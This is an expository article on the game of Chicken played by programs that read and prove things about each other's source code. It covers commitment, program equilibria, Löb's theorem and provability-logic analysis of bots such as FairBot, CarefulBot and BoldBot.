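# The Game of Chicken Between Programs That Can Prove Things About Each Other

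## Chicken, commitment, and programs that read each other

Chicken is a game for two players in which each does best by standing firm while the other gives way, and both do worst if neither gives way. The name comes from a contest between two drivers heading toward each other on a narrow road. The one who swerves is the "chicken", and if neither swerves they crash. Political scientists use the game to model nuclear standoffs, and economists use it to model hard bargaining. Biologists call the same game hawk–dove and use it to model two animals contesting a piece of food or territory.

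Researchers in open-source game theory, a field between game theory, logic and computer science, study what happens when computer programs play games like Chicken and can read each other's source code before moving. Each program can try to prove what the other will do. Human drivers can settle Chicken by committing early, where the other driver can see it. With programs that read each other, it makes little sense to say that one committed earlier, and the outcome depends on which program's choice is conditional on the other's.

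### The payoffs

Each cell lists the payoff of the player who picks the row, then the payoff of the player who picks the column.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| **Row goes straight** | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Chicken is easy to confuse with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each cooperate or defect, because both games have the same top two outcomes. A player likes best to press ahead while the other holds back (3), and next best for both to hold back (2). The games differ in how they rank the other two outcomes. In Chicken, crashing is worse than yielding to someone who goes straight, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is a little better than cooperating with someone who defects. Swapping the 1s and the 0s in the table would turn it into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Going straight would then be better whatever the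 other player did (3 rather than 2, 1 rather than 0), so neither player would need to predict the other's move. In Chicken, the best move is always the opposite of the other player's, so it helps a lot to predict that move correctly.

In the biologists' version, hawk–dove, two animals contest a resource of value V, and an escalated fight costs C. The encyclopedia article *Chicken (game)* gives the usual payoffs as V/2 each for two doves, V for a hawk and 0 for a dove when they meet, and (V − C)/2 each for two hawks. With V = 2 and C = 4, each payoff is 1 less than in the table above. If C is less than V, fighting back against a hawk beats yielding, so the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma.

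A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Both drivers swerving is not an equilibrium, because either could get 3 instead of 2 by going straight. Nor is both going straight, because either could get 1 instead of 0 by swerving. The two cells in which one driver goes straight and the other swerves are both equilibria. The driver going straight already gets 3, the highest payoff, and the one swerving would get 0 instead of 1 by going straight. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which they go straight, but the two are mirror images, so the payoffs provide no basis for choosing between them.

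In a third equilibrium, both players randomise. Let p be the probability that the other player goes straight. Swerving then yields 2(1 − p) + 1p = 2 − p on average, and going straight yields 3(1 − p). A player has reason to randomise only when the two are equal, so 2 − p = 3 − 3p, which gives p = 1/2. Each of the four outcomes then occurs a quarter of the time, so the cars crash in 25% of games and each player's expected payoff is (2 + 3 + 1 + 0)/4 = 1.5. This is the only equilibrium in which the two players behave alike, but both would do better if both swerved.

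### Moving first and being seen

Now one driver chooses first while the other watches. If the first goes straight, the second swerves to get 1 rather than 0. If the first swerves, the second goes straight and the first gets 1. So the first driver goes straight and gets 3, twice the expected payoff in the randomising equilibrium.

The watching matters as much as the going first. Suppose the first driver has settled on going straight, but the second can't see this and keeps randomising at 1/2. The first driver then gets 3 half the time and 0 the other half, an average of 1.5, and has gained nothing by the resolution. (In a Prisoner's Dilemma a visible first move gains nothing either, because the second player defects in any case.)

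The general account of such moves comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, took up situations where more for one side means less for the other but both would rather settle than not. One of his examples is practically Chicken: two dynamite trucks meet on a road wide enough for one, and somebody has to back up. Wherever the two sides settle, at least one of them would have been willing to give more ground, and the other side knows it, so the logic of the situation doesn't single out an answer. Schelling looked for the answer in tactics, and above all in the deliberate, irreversible surrender of one's own options. In his words, "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". (Schelling, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, recalled that he hit on the idea as a graduate student, from reviews of the founding book of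 game theory rather than from the book.)

His example is the sale of a house. The buyer values it at $20,000 and would like to pay $16,000. Saying he won't pay more achieves little, because the seller knows he would. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and agrees to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, for a house he values at $20,000. Once the buyer shows the seller the bet, the seller can either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

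The trick works only if the commitment is irrevocable and plain to the other side. The bet may not be irrevocable, because the seller could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel it. If the seller doesn't know about the bet, the buyer has given up his flexibility for nothing. Neither condition requires intelligence or skill, which Schelling thought could even hurt. For example, a man who threatens to stab himself on your porch unless you give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

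For drivers, the matching tactic is to pull off the steering wheel and throw it out of the window. *Chicken (game)* traces the disabled steering wheel to *On Escalation* (1965), by the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn. If the other driver sees the wheel go, he has to swerve. If he doesn't see it, the first driver has only made a crash harder to avoid, and if both drivers throw out their wheels, neither can avoid it.

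Schelling had worked through the second kind of failure nine years earlier. He imagined a culture in which the words "cross my heart" bind the speaker absolutely. When two people bargain face to face, the first to name a price with those words wins, and the other can only accept or refuse. If they bargain by letter instead, and the oath binds from the moment of signature, each may sign before the other's letter arrives. Both are then bound to incompatible prices, and there is no sale. Schelling added that the delay may favour a party known to be unreachable by mail, because no letter can deter that party from committing.

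Kahn saw both the appeal and the danger of such tactics. He wrote that a side desperate to settle without any risk will probably get a very bad bargain, but also that the chance of war from playing chicken once too often may be very high. A reviewer for The New York Review of Books picked out both passages in July 1965.

### Programs as players

A program is a natural commitment device. Once it is running, its code determines what it does, and the other player can see exactly what that is from a copy of the code, provided the copy is genuine.

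*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the resulting situation as one game stacked on another, a framework taken from the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz. Two programs play the lower game, which here is Chicken. Each receives the other's source code as text and then returns a move. The programs' designers play the upper game, called the program game. Each designer's move is the choice of which program to submit, and the designers receive the payoffs.

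A program equilibrium is a pair of submitted programs such that neither designer would gain by submitting a different one. SwerveBot always swerves and NerveBot always goes straight, regardless of the code they read. Two SwerveBots earn 2 each, but either designer could get 3 by submitting NerveBot instead, so the pair isn't stable. Two NerveBots crash, and either designer could get 1 by switching to SwerveBot, so that pair isn't stable either. NerveBot against SwerveBot is stable for the same reason as the matching cell of the table.

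So far the program game adds nothing to the ordinary one, because neither program uses the other's code. A best-responder works out the other program's move and plays whichever move has the highest payoff against it. Against SwerveBot it goes straight and earns 3. Against NerveBot it swerves and earns 1, the most any program can earn against NerveBot. NerveBot and the best-responder therefore form a program equilibrium, in which NerveBot earns 3 even though it ignores the other program's code, and the best-responder earns 1. Programs that condition on each other's code in subtler ways can sustain many other outcomes, including some that are not equilibria of the ordinary game.

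The framework can also describe human institutions. Critch and colleagues point out that Ehud Kalai and his co-authors, who built a similar framework, had such institutions in mind, with a legal contract or a pricing policy in the role of the code. Critch and colleagues also doubt that it makes sense to model designers as having settled into an equilibrium if they can't predict the outcome of even one game between two fully specified programs. Their results, one of which comes up below, suggest that people often can't make such predictions.

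### Logical order

Suppose one designer finishes a best-responder in March, another finishes NerveBot in June, and the two programs meet in July. The best-responder swerves even though it was written first, because its choice depends on what NerveBot does, and NerveBot goes straight against any opponent. NerveBot has the advantage of the driver without a steering wheel because the best-responder can read NerveBot's code and NerveBot doesn't read its opponent's.

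The order that matters here is logical. A choice comes first if it is settled without regard to the other choice, and second if it depends on reasoning about the other. The essay *In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* makes the same point with the term "strategic time" and grounds it in ordinary game theory. Game theorists call two moves simultaneous when each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one moves earlier. They call moves sequential when one player knows the other's choice and can respond to it. A program that can work out another program's move from its code therefore has a second mover's information, even if the other program hasn't run yet. A program whose move others can work out, and whose move doesn't respond to theirs, is in the position of a first mover whose move is visible. It resembles Schelling's bargainer who can't be reached by mail,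 except that the other player has already learned of its commitment.

A program that comes first in logical order and is read by a best-responder can choose which of the two pure equilibria the pair reaches, but it must choose the better one for itself to benefit. SwerveBot is as readable as NerveBot and as early in logical order, but it chooses the worse equilibrium and gets 1. A fixed choice also doesn't help against another fixed choice, as when two NerveBots crash. If both designers see the advantage of not reading the other program, both have a reason to commit to going straight, which is how races to commit start.

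Access to source code also lets each player's decision depend on the other's, which can't happen between drivers. The essay lists this loop as one of four ways two decisions can be related. In the other three, neither decision depends on the other, only the first depends on the second, or only the second depends on the first. Two best-responders are in a loop. If each tries to find out the other's move by running the other's code, the first simulates the second, which simulates the first, and so on without end, so neither program ever moves.

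### Proofs about programs

A program can avoid the endless simulation by reasoning about the other's code instead of running it. A person knows that NerveBot goes straight in the same way, because its code contains no other action. The researchers use formal proof to let programs reason this way.

A proof system consists of a list of axioms and some rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite text in which every line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Given enough time, a program can also find proofs without any insight. Critch and colleagues' search procedure runs the checker on every string of text up to some length, in alphabetical order. This is very slow, but their results don't depend on the order of the search, and a cleverer search would also work.

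The usual system is Peano Arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction (if something holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, it holds of every number). We can use PA to study programs because any text, including source code, can be encoded as a number, and the steps of a computation then become relations between numbers. "This program swerves when it reads that program" becomes a statement of arithmetic, which PA may or may not prove.

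The limit on proof length matters. Critch and colleagues consider a program that, like NerveBot, always makes the hostile move. A search limited to 10 characters can't find a proof that it does so, because any proof would be longer than that. A limit of a billion characters, around 200,000 pages, should be plenty in any reasonable system. The idealised case, in which the search covers every possible proof, is easier to analyse, but no physical machine could carry out such a search.

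A system is sound if everything it proves is true. A program that acts on proofs in a sound system may fail to prove some truths, but it never acts on a falsehood. FairBot swerves if it proves that the other program swerves, and otherwise goes straight. If its proof system is sound, FairBot swerves only when the other program does too, so it never ends up as the lone swerver with a payoff of 1. Critch and colleagues prove this for DupocBot, the version with a limited search, and call the property unexploitability. They list it among the program's advantages, which is reasonable in games where yielding alone is the worst outcome. In Chicken, a crash is worse, and FairBot crashes against NerveBot, getting 0 when it could have had 1 by swerving.

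What does FairBot do against a copy of itself? It swerves if it finds a proof that the copy swerves, and the copy swerves if it finds a proof that the original does. This looks like the endless simulation again, with proofs about proofs about proofs, and one would expect the search to find nothing and both programs to go straight. Critch and colleagues put the question about DupocBot to roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, and about 95% of them expected just that. They were wrong. Given a long enough search, both programs find the proof and both swerve. (The setting was one of cooperating and defecting, but the programs never look at the payoffs, so the result carries over to Chicken.)

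The reason is Löb's theorem, which says that if a system proves □C → C, where □C means "C is provable", then it also proves C. Let C be the statement that both FairBots swerve. If C has a proof, both programs' searches find it and both programs swerve, so C is true. PA can prove this implication from the source code, so by Löb's theorem it also proves C. Both searches find that proof, and both programs swerve.

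The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence that refers to itself, which in this case is "If this sentence is provable, both programs swerve." Suppose the sentence is provable. Then PA can also prove that it is provable, since checking a proof is only arithmetic, and from these two facts PA proves that both programs swerve. A proof of that makes them swerve. So if the sentence is provable, both programs swerve, which is what the sentence claims. This argument proves the sentence, so it is provable and both programs do swerve. The self-reference lets the proof finish in a finite number of lines, whereas simulation would run forever. Critch and colleagues still find this explanation somewhat unsatisfying intuitively. They conjecture that there is a more direct proof, which starts from the statement that it is itself a proof that both programs swerve, concludes that this outcome is provable,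 and derives the outcome from that.

The theorem can also lead to mutual defection. Critch and colleagues study a program that cooperates unless it proves that the other program defects. It sounds more generous than DupocBot, but if two copies play each other and search long enough for a proof, each proves that the other defects, so both defect.

Löb's theorem also limits what a system can prove about itself. Even if PA is sound, it can prove □C → C only for statements C that it also proves. Let C be "0 = 1". Then proving □C → C amounts to proving that PA never proves 0 = 1, which means that PA is consistent. If PA proved that, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove 0 = 1. So if PA is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

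We can add the missing statement as a new axiom. PA+1 is PA together with the axiom that PA is consistent. PA+2 is PA+1 together with the axiom that PA+1 is consistent, and so on up to PA+n for any n. If PA is sound, so are all the others, and each proves something the one below it can't.

When programs read each other, the extra axioms determine which programs can predict which others. Consider CarefulBot, which goes straight if it proves that the other program swerves, and otherwise swerves. Suppose it searches all the proofs of PA and plays against NerveBot. NerveBot goes straight, so CarefulBot finds no proof that NerveBot swerves, and therefore CarefulBot swerves. PA can't prove this, because PA proves that NerveBot goes straight. A proof that NerveBot swerves would then be a contradiction in PA, so saying that CarefulBot finds no such proof amounts to saying that PA is consistent. PA+1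 has the consistency of PA as an axiom, so it proves in a few lines that CarefulBot swerves.

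## What visible programs can sustain in equilibrium

A pair of SwerveBots is unstable because SwerveBot swerves against every program, including NerveBot. A program that reads its opponent's code can instead swerve against one particular program and go straight against all others. It needs no proofs to do this, because it can compare the opponent's code with the code of that particular program.

### Punishing any change of program

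Suppose both designers submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, swerve. Otherwise, go straight." The texts match, so both programs swerve and each designer gets 2. If one designer submits anything else, the texts differ, so the other program goes straight and the designer who switched gets at most 1. Neither designer gains by switching, so this is a program equilibrium in which both players swerve. No equilibrium of ordinary Chicken has both players swerving with certainty.

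Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) turned this trick into a general theorem. A player's minimax value is the lowest payoff the opponent can hold the player to if the player knows the opponent's strategy and responds as well as possible. In a two-player game, if the players can reach a pair of payoffs by randomising independently of each other, and each gets at least their minimax value, then some program equilibrium yields exactly those payoffs.

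The proof constructs the program. Let s₁ and s₂ be the strategies that produce the target payoffs, and let m₁ and m₂ be the harshest punishments, so that m₁ is what player 1 does to hold player 2 to the minimax value, and m₂ is the reverse. Both designers submit the same text:

- If the other program's text is identical to mine, play s₁ if I am player 1 and s₂ if I am player 2.
- Otherwise, play m₁ if I am player 1 and m₂ if I am player 2.

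When the texts match, the players get the target payoffs. If player 2's designer submits a different text, player 1's program plays m₁, and player 2 gets at most the minimax value, which is no more than the target. The same holds with the players' roles swapped. Each program must receive as input which player it represents, because otherwise two identical texts could never produce an unequal result like 3 and 1.

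Game theorists call a result like this a folk theorem. The original folk theorem is about repeated games, where players keep to an arrangement because the others would punish them in later rounds for breaking it. Here there is only one round, but a program can detect a change in the other's text before choosing its own move, so it can punish the change in that same round.

The construction also avoids the endless loop in which each program simulates the other, because neither program has to compute what the other will do. In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai, Kalai and colleagues (2010) illustrate the same problem in human commitments with two retailers who both advertise a price of $500 and promise to undercut any competitor by $50. No pair of prices satisfies both promises. If each retailer's price depends on the wording of the other's advertisement rather than on the other's resulting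 price, every pair of advertisements determines both prices.

A program can refer to its own text without quoting it in full, which would require the program to be longer than itself. Tennenholtz's programming language has a keyword that stands for the program's own text. Oesterheld (2022) points out in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that, without such a keyword, a programmer can use a known technique for writing programs that reproduce their own source code.

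### The payoffs Chicken allows

To apply the theorem to Chicken, we need the minimax value. If the punisher goes straight with probability q, the other player's payoffs are again 3(1 − q) for going straight and 2 − q for swerving. When q is at most 1/2, going straight is at least as good as swerving and gives a payoff of at least 1.5. When q is above 1/2, swerving is better, and its payoff falls steadily to 1 at q = 1. So the harshest punishment is to go straight for certain, and the minimax value is 1.

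No program equilibrium can give either player less than 1, because SwerveBot gets at least 1 against any program. A designer who expected less would submit SwerveBot instead. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) states Tennenholtz's theorem in both directions: program equilibria can reach every feasible payoff pair that gives each player at least 1, and no others.

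With player 1's payoff on the horizontal axis and player 2's on the vertical axis, the payoffs that program equilibria can sustain fill a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (3, 1) and (1, 3). Along the long side, from (3, 1) to (1, 3), the payoffs add up to 4 and the players never crash. The midpoint of that side is (2, 2). Crashes become more frequent as the payoffs move from the long side toward (1, 1).

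Independent randomising reaches every point of the triangle. If player 1 goes straight with probability p and player 2 with probability q, their payoffs are

- player 1: 2 + p − q − 2pq
- player 2: 2 − p + q − 2pq

The difference between the payoffs is 2(p − q), and their sum is 4(1 − pq). To reach a target pair of payoffs, we choose p and q to give the right difference and sum. For example, payoffs of 2 and 1 require p − q = 0.5 and pq = 0.25, so player 1 goes straight about 81% of the time and player 2 about 31%. In ordinary Chicken, player 2 would then do better to swerve every time. In the program game, if player 2's designer made that change, player 1's program would always go straight, and player 2 would still get 1.

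The two unequal corners don't need this machinery, since NerveBot against SwerveBot is already stable. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) proves that if fixed moves form an equilibrium in an ordinary game, programs that always make those moves form an equilibrium when players submit programs instead. Ordinary Chicken has only those two equilibria and the randomising one, with payoffs (1.5, 1.5). Programs that condition on each other's code can also sustain the rest of the triangle, including (2, 2).

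In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a program punishes by defecting, which is the best move against any opponent anyway. But in Chicken, a program that punishes NerveBot by going straight gives up the 1 it could have had by swerving, as FairBot does. A human driver who threatened this might well back down at the last moment, and the other driver might count on it. A program can't back down, which makes the threat effective but also means that the program carries it out even when it fails to deter the opponent.

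### Crashing half the time

The triangle also contains outcomes that nobody would want. Suppose both designers submit a program that goes straight with probability q if the texts match and always goes straight if they don't. The programs then both go straight with probability q², and each designer gets 2(1 − q²) on average.

| Probability q of going straight | Chance of a crash | Average payoff to each |
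|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2 |
| 0.25 | 6.25% | 1.875 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.5 |
| 0.6 | 36% | 1.28 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 1.02 |
| 0.71 | just over 50% | 0.99 |

Any payoff down to 1 can be sustained in equilibrium. When each program goes straight with probability q = 0.7, the cars crash in almost half of all games, and both designers would much prefer q = 0. But neither can get there alone, because lowering q in one program changes its text, and the other program responds by going straight. Submitting SwerveBot yields 1, less than the 1.02 from staying at q = 0.7. The highest q that can be sustained is 1/√2, or about 0.71, where the chance of a crash is exactly 50%.

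No program equilibrium can have more than a 50% chance of a crash. Every outcome of Chicken except a crash gives the two players a total of 4, and a crash gives them nothing. If a crash happens with probability c, their average payoffs add up to 4(1 − c). Each player can secure 1, so the sum must be at least 2, and c can't exceed 1/2. That maximum is twice the 25% chance of a crash in the worst equilibrium for drivers who can't read each other.

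### Lotteries that neither side can rig

Tennenholtz's theorem covers only players who randomise independently. In some games, both players could do better by tying their moves to the same random event. Kalai and colleagues use a game in which two players can each fight or relinquish. They get 2 each if both fight and nothing if both relinquish. If only one fights, the fighter gets 10 and the other gets 0. If a fair coin decides who fights, each player gets 5 on average. If instead each fights independently with probability p, each gets 10p − 8p² on average, which is at most 3.125.

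Kalai and colleagues prove that conditional commitments can also sustain these correlated outcomes. For any two-player game with finitely many moves, they construct a single set of commitment devices whose equilibria yield every pair of payoffs that the players can reach by correlating their moves, as long as each player gets at least their minimax value.

In Kalai and colleagues' construction, each player submits a description of a lottery over the outcomes, a number between 0 and 1, and a fallback move. If the two lotteries differ, both players make their fallback moves. If they are the same, the devices add the two numbers, drop the whole-number part, and use the remainder to draw the outcome. For example, a lottery in Chicken might have player 1 go straight if the remainder is below 0.5 and player 2 go straight otherwise. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the sum is 1.3, the remainder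 is 0.3, and player 1 goes straight. If one player picks a number uniformly at random, the remainder is uniformly random whatever number the other picks, so the other can't rig the draw. This works only if a device can't adjust its number to the other's, and Kalai and colleagues exclude devices that could.

They also require participation to be voluntary, so each player may decline to commit and just make a move. This freedom helps little in Chicken, because the other player then falls back on going straight, and whoever declines gets at most 1.

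With this payoff table, correlation adds no new pair of average payoffs. Independent randomising already reaches every point in the triangle, because both swerving gives the same 2 each as a coin toss over who swerves. This depends on the particular payoffs, since if both swerving gave 1.5 each, a coin toss would still give 2 each, while independent randomising could give the two players equal payoffs of at most 1.6. Correlation does change how the players can reach (2, 2). With a coin toss, the player who has to swerve faces an opponent who is going straight, so swerving is the best move even without a threat of punishment. This makes shared randomness a candidate remedy for clashes.

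### Copies that aren't exact

The program that swerves only against an exact copy of itself is called CliqueBot. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) gave it that name in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* because it cooperates only within a clique of identical programs. They trace the idea to 1980s papers on the Prisoner's Dilemma by R. Preston McAfee and by J. V. Howard.

CliqueBot treats every program outside its clique the same way, so a single extra space in a program's code is enough to exclude it. Cooper and colleagues imagine someone in another community writing a slightly different CliqueBot, with the same purpose and the same rule. In the Prisoner's Dilemma the two versions defect against each other, which leaves both players where they would have been without reading any code. If the payoffs are those of the Chicken table with the 1s and 0s swapped, each gets 1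 instead of 2. In Chicken both versions go straight and crash. Each designer gets 0, less than SwerveBot would have earned, even though both wanted to swerve and wrote programs that would have done so with the right partner.

Ideally, a CliqueBot would swerve against any program that behaves as it does, but Rice's theorem, a basic result in computer science, implies that no program can decide in every case whether another behaves the same way. A designer could make the CliqueBot ignore spaces and comments, or give it a list of approved programs. Barasz and colleagues call the list a patch that doesn't solve the problem, because somebody has to work out in advance which programs belong on it. Adding a program to the list also changes the CliqueBot's own text, so it may no longer match the version on another program's list.

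Programs that judge others by their behaviour, such as FairBot, are less brittle than CliqueBot. Oesterheld compared CliqueBot with four other programs that cooperate with their own copies in the Prisoner's Dilemma, some based on proof and one on simulation. Given suitable settings, the four all cooperate with one another, but CliqueBot and each of the four defect against each other. In Chicken, CliqueBot crashes into these programs, which would have swerved for a more tolerant partner.

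Some equilibria disappear when programs judge each other by behaviour instead of by text. A text comparison detects every change, including a small change in how often a program goes straight. A program that simulates the other observes only the move the other makes in the simulation, and a single move is weak evidence of the probabilities behind it. Cooper and colleagues prove that simulating programs can sustain any achievable payoffs above the minimax values if they share a source of randomness. Without one, they can't sustain the full range of payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem.

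### Choosing among the equilibria

Letting programs read each other's code adds equilibria but doesn't determine which one they will play. Game theorists call this the equilibrium selection problem. Ordinary Chicken already has it, because it has two mirror-image equilibria. The problem is larger in the program game, where every point of the triangle is a possible target and infinitely many program texts could implement each one.

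Kalai and colleagues compare the situation to a real estate office with a vast stack of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. The two are unlikely to pick the same contract without talking, but Kalai and colleagues think it fairly likely that people who can talk first will settle on one, even if nothing they say is binding.

A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *kidnapping and the game of chicken* similarly argues that once the players have decided to use a CliqueBot, they only have to pick the same one, much as drivers have to pick the same side of the road. The commenter considers this easier than the original game because one player can simply send the other a message. That is true if the cliques treat both players alike. But one clique gives player 1 the payoff of 3 and another gives it to player 2, so the sender can name the clique that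 favours them. The recipient gets 1 by joining and no more than 1 by refusing. The sender therefore regains the advantage of a visible first move, and if both players can send messages, they again have to settle who yields.

Selecting an equilibrium looks easier in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues found equilibria among eight programs with full, partial and no cooperation, worth 2, 1.5 and 0 to each player. They then simulated populations in which programs meet at random and those with above-average payoffs become more common. Every simulated population of the eight programs ended in full cooperation, as did 97.5% of those in a ten-program version. But these simulations selected an equilibrium through the growth of successful programs over many encounters, and both players rank the three kinds of equilibrium the same way. In Chicken the players disagree about (3, 1) and (1,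 3), so the result is weak evidence about how programs would settle that game.

Designers who submit their programs once, without talking, have to guess what the other will submit. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) use the example of two assistants negotiating a meeting time to show how reasonable guesses can lead to a clash. The same can happen in Chicken. Suppose each designer suspects that the other will submit a program that swerves against NerveBot and goes straight against everything else. That program would be a sensible choice, since it beats any program that yields and avoids a crash with NerveBot, which never yields. Against it, NerveBot gets 3 and every other program gets at most 1. If the only other possibility is that the opponent is also NerveBot, submitting NerveBot has the higher expected payoff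 whenever the suspected program has a probability above 1/3. Both designers may reason this way and submit NerveBot, and the two programs then crash, because the designers can read each other's programs only when it is too late to change their own.

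## Programs that act on proofs about each other

A designer who can't guess which program the other will submit can submit a best-responder, which predicts its opponent's move and plays the best reply. But two best-responders that simulate each other never finish and so never move, so a best-responder has to look for proofs about its opponent's move instead. It then needs a default move for when it finds no proof either way, and this default decides many of its games.

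### Five programs as formulas

We can write a program's rule as a formula. Let X be the statement that the program swerves against its opponent, and Y the statement that the opponent swerves against it. As before, □Y means that Y is provable, for now in PA. The symbol ¬ means "not", so ¬Y means that the opponent goes straight. The symbol ↔ means "exactly when".

A best-responder's rule would be X ↔ ¬Y. When two copies of the same best-responder play each other, X and Y must have the same truth value, so the rule becomes X ↔ ¬X, which is a contradiction. When the best-responders have different code, the rules have two solutions, one where the first program yields and one where the second does, and the rules don't determine which occurs.

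A theorem of provability logic, the branch of logic that studies □, excludes both problems. It applies when Y appears in the rule only inside a □, so that the program responds to what is provable about its opponent and not directly to what the opponent does. Boolos (2010), in *The fixed point theorem*, credits the result to Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin, who found it independently. Barasz and colleagues apply it to pairs of programs. If both rules have this form, they have exactly one solution, so the game has a definite result. That result depends only on the formulas, so a designer can rewrite the code in another programming language without affecting it. (CliqueBot, which compares texts, has no formula of this kind.)

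The best-responder's rule doesn't qualify, because its Y is outside any □. CarefulBot and BoldBot are two simple repairs. CarefulBot swerves unless the other program provably swerves, and BoldBot swerves only if the other program provably goes straight. Both make the best response to the other program's move when there is a proof of it, but when there is no proof, CarefulBot swerves and BoldBot goes straight.

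| Program | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| SwerveBot | X ↔ ⊤ (always true) | Always swerves |
| NerveBot | X ↔ ⊥ (always false) | Always goes straight |
| CarefulBot | X ↔ ¬□Y | Swerves unless it proves that the other swerves |
| BoldBot | X ↔ □¬Y | Goes straight unless it proves that the other goes straight |
| FairBot | X ↔ □Y | Goes straight unless it proves that the other swerves |

CarefulBot, BoldBot and FairBot search all proofs in PA, however long. FairBot with a limit on proof length is called DupocBot, which Duclaux and colleagues expand as "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation".

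### A wrong theorem about BoldBot

The names CarefulBot and BoldBot come from a discussion under a LessWrong post, *Modal Chicken*. The post aims to adapt the programs of Barasz and colleagues from the Prisoner's Dilemma to Chicken, and starts with the best-responder's rule, "I swerve if and only if my opponent doesn't swerve." Its formal version of this rule is BoldBot's, but the post calls the program CarefulBot and claims to prove that it swerves against itself.

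A commenter found the flaw. The proof went from the claim that the program makes a certain move to the claim that this is provable, but a statement can be true without being provable. The conclusion is also wrong if PA is sound, because two BoldBots must then crash. BoldBot swerves against its copy only when it has proved that the copy goes straight. But the copy runs the same code against the same opponent, so it would swerve too, and PA would have proved a falsehood.

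The same commenter thought a program that goes straight unless it has a proof hardly deserved to be called careful, and suggested one that swerves unless it can prove that the other program swerves. Another commenter proposed calling that program CarefulBot and changing the original's name to BoldBot.

### Working out a game rank by rank

The argument about the two BoldBots relies on their being identical. For other pairs, we can use a mechanical method that doesn't require searching for proofs. *Fixed point theorem of provability logic*, an entry on Arbital, a website of mathematical explanations, sets out the method with worked examples. We evaluate each formula at rank 0, then at rank 1, and so on, using the rule that □A is true at rank k if A is true at every rank below k. There are no ranks below 0, so every □ statement is true at rank 0, including □⊥, the statement that PA proves a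 falsehood.

Each rank stands for a hypothesis about how far up the tower PA, PA+1, PA+2 the systems stay consistent. At rank 0, PA is inconsistent, and an inconsistent system proves everything. At rank 1, PA is consistent but PA+1 isn't. At rank 2, PA+1 is consistent but PA+2 isn't. If PA is sound, every system in the tower is consistent, so all these hypotheses are false. But PA can't refute any of them, so it proves a statement about these programs only if the statement holds at every rank. PA+1 has an axiom that excludes rank 0, PA+2 also excludes rank 1, and so on.

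The real move is the one the formula settles on as the rank rises. *Modal combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* explains why it always settles. Once A has failed at some rank, □A is false at every higher rank, so a □ statement changes at most once, from true to false. A rule built from finitely many such statements can therefore change only finitely often.

Take two CarefulBots. They make the same move, so the rule X ↔ ¬□Y becomes X ↔ ¬□X.

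- At rank 0, □X is true, so both go straight.
- At rank 1, □X is false, because X failed at rank 0. Both swerve.
- At every higher rank, □X is still false because of rank 0, and both swerve.

The formula settles on swerving, and each designer gets 2. It describes a sentence that is true exactly when it is unprovable, the kind Gödel used to prove his incompleteness theorems. Arbital uses the same table to show that this sentence is equivalent to the consistency of PA, so PA can't prove that two CarefulBots swerve, though PA+1 can. In general, if a result holds from rank n onward and fails at the rank just below, PA+n is the first system in the tower that proves it.

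*Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* gives a more intuitive picture, in which the levels are the player, the player imagining the opponent, the player imagining the opponent imagining the player, and so on. Each step down in rank goes one level deeper into this imagining. At rank 0 there is nobody left to imagine, so any claim about what the next level would contain is true by default.

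### Every pairing

SwerveBot swerves at every rank, so CarefulBot proves this and goes straight, while FairBot proves it and swerves. BoldBot swerves against SwerveBot at rank 0, where everything is provable, and goes straight from rank 1 on. Against NerveBot, which always goes straight, BoldBot swerves at every rank, while CarefulBot goes straight at rank 0 and swerves from rank 1 on. FairBot swerves against NerveBot at rank 0 but goes straight from rank 1 on, so it crashes.

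The remaining games are among CarefulBot, BoldBot and FairBot. The moves are listed in the same order as the names, and nothing changes from rank 2 on.

| Pairing | Rank 0 | Rank 1 | Rank 2 and above |
|---|---|---|---|
| CarefulBot, CarefulBot | straight, straight | swerve, swerve | swerve, swerve |
| BoldBot, BoldBot | swerve, swerve | straight, straight | straight, straight |
| FairBot, FairBot | swerve, swerve | swerve, swerve | swerve, swerve |
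| CarefulBot, BoldBot | straight, swerve | straight, swerve | straight, swerve |
| FairBot, CarefulBot | swerve, straight | straight, straight | straight, swerve |
| FairBot, BoldBot | swerve, swerve | swerve, straight | straight, straight |

FairBot against CarefulBot takes the most steps. At rank 1, FairBot goes straight because CarefulBot didn't swerve at rank 0. CarefulBot also goes straight, because FairBot swerved at rank 0, the only lower rank. At rank 2, CarefulBot's move also depends on what FairBot did at rank 1. FairBot went straight there, so "FairBot swerves" is no longer provable and CarefulBot swerves. FairBot ends up with 3 and CarefulBot with 1.

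We can check this result without ranks. Suppose FairBot found a proof that CarefulBot swerves. Then FairBot would swerve. CarefulBot could prove this by finding the same proof, so CarefulBot would go straight and the proof would be wrong. So FairBot finds no such proof and goes straight. CarefulBot can't prove that FairBot swerves, because that is false, so CarefulBot swerves.

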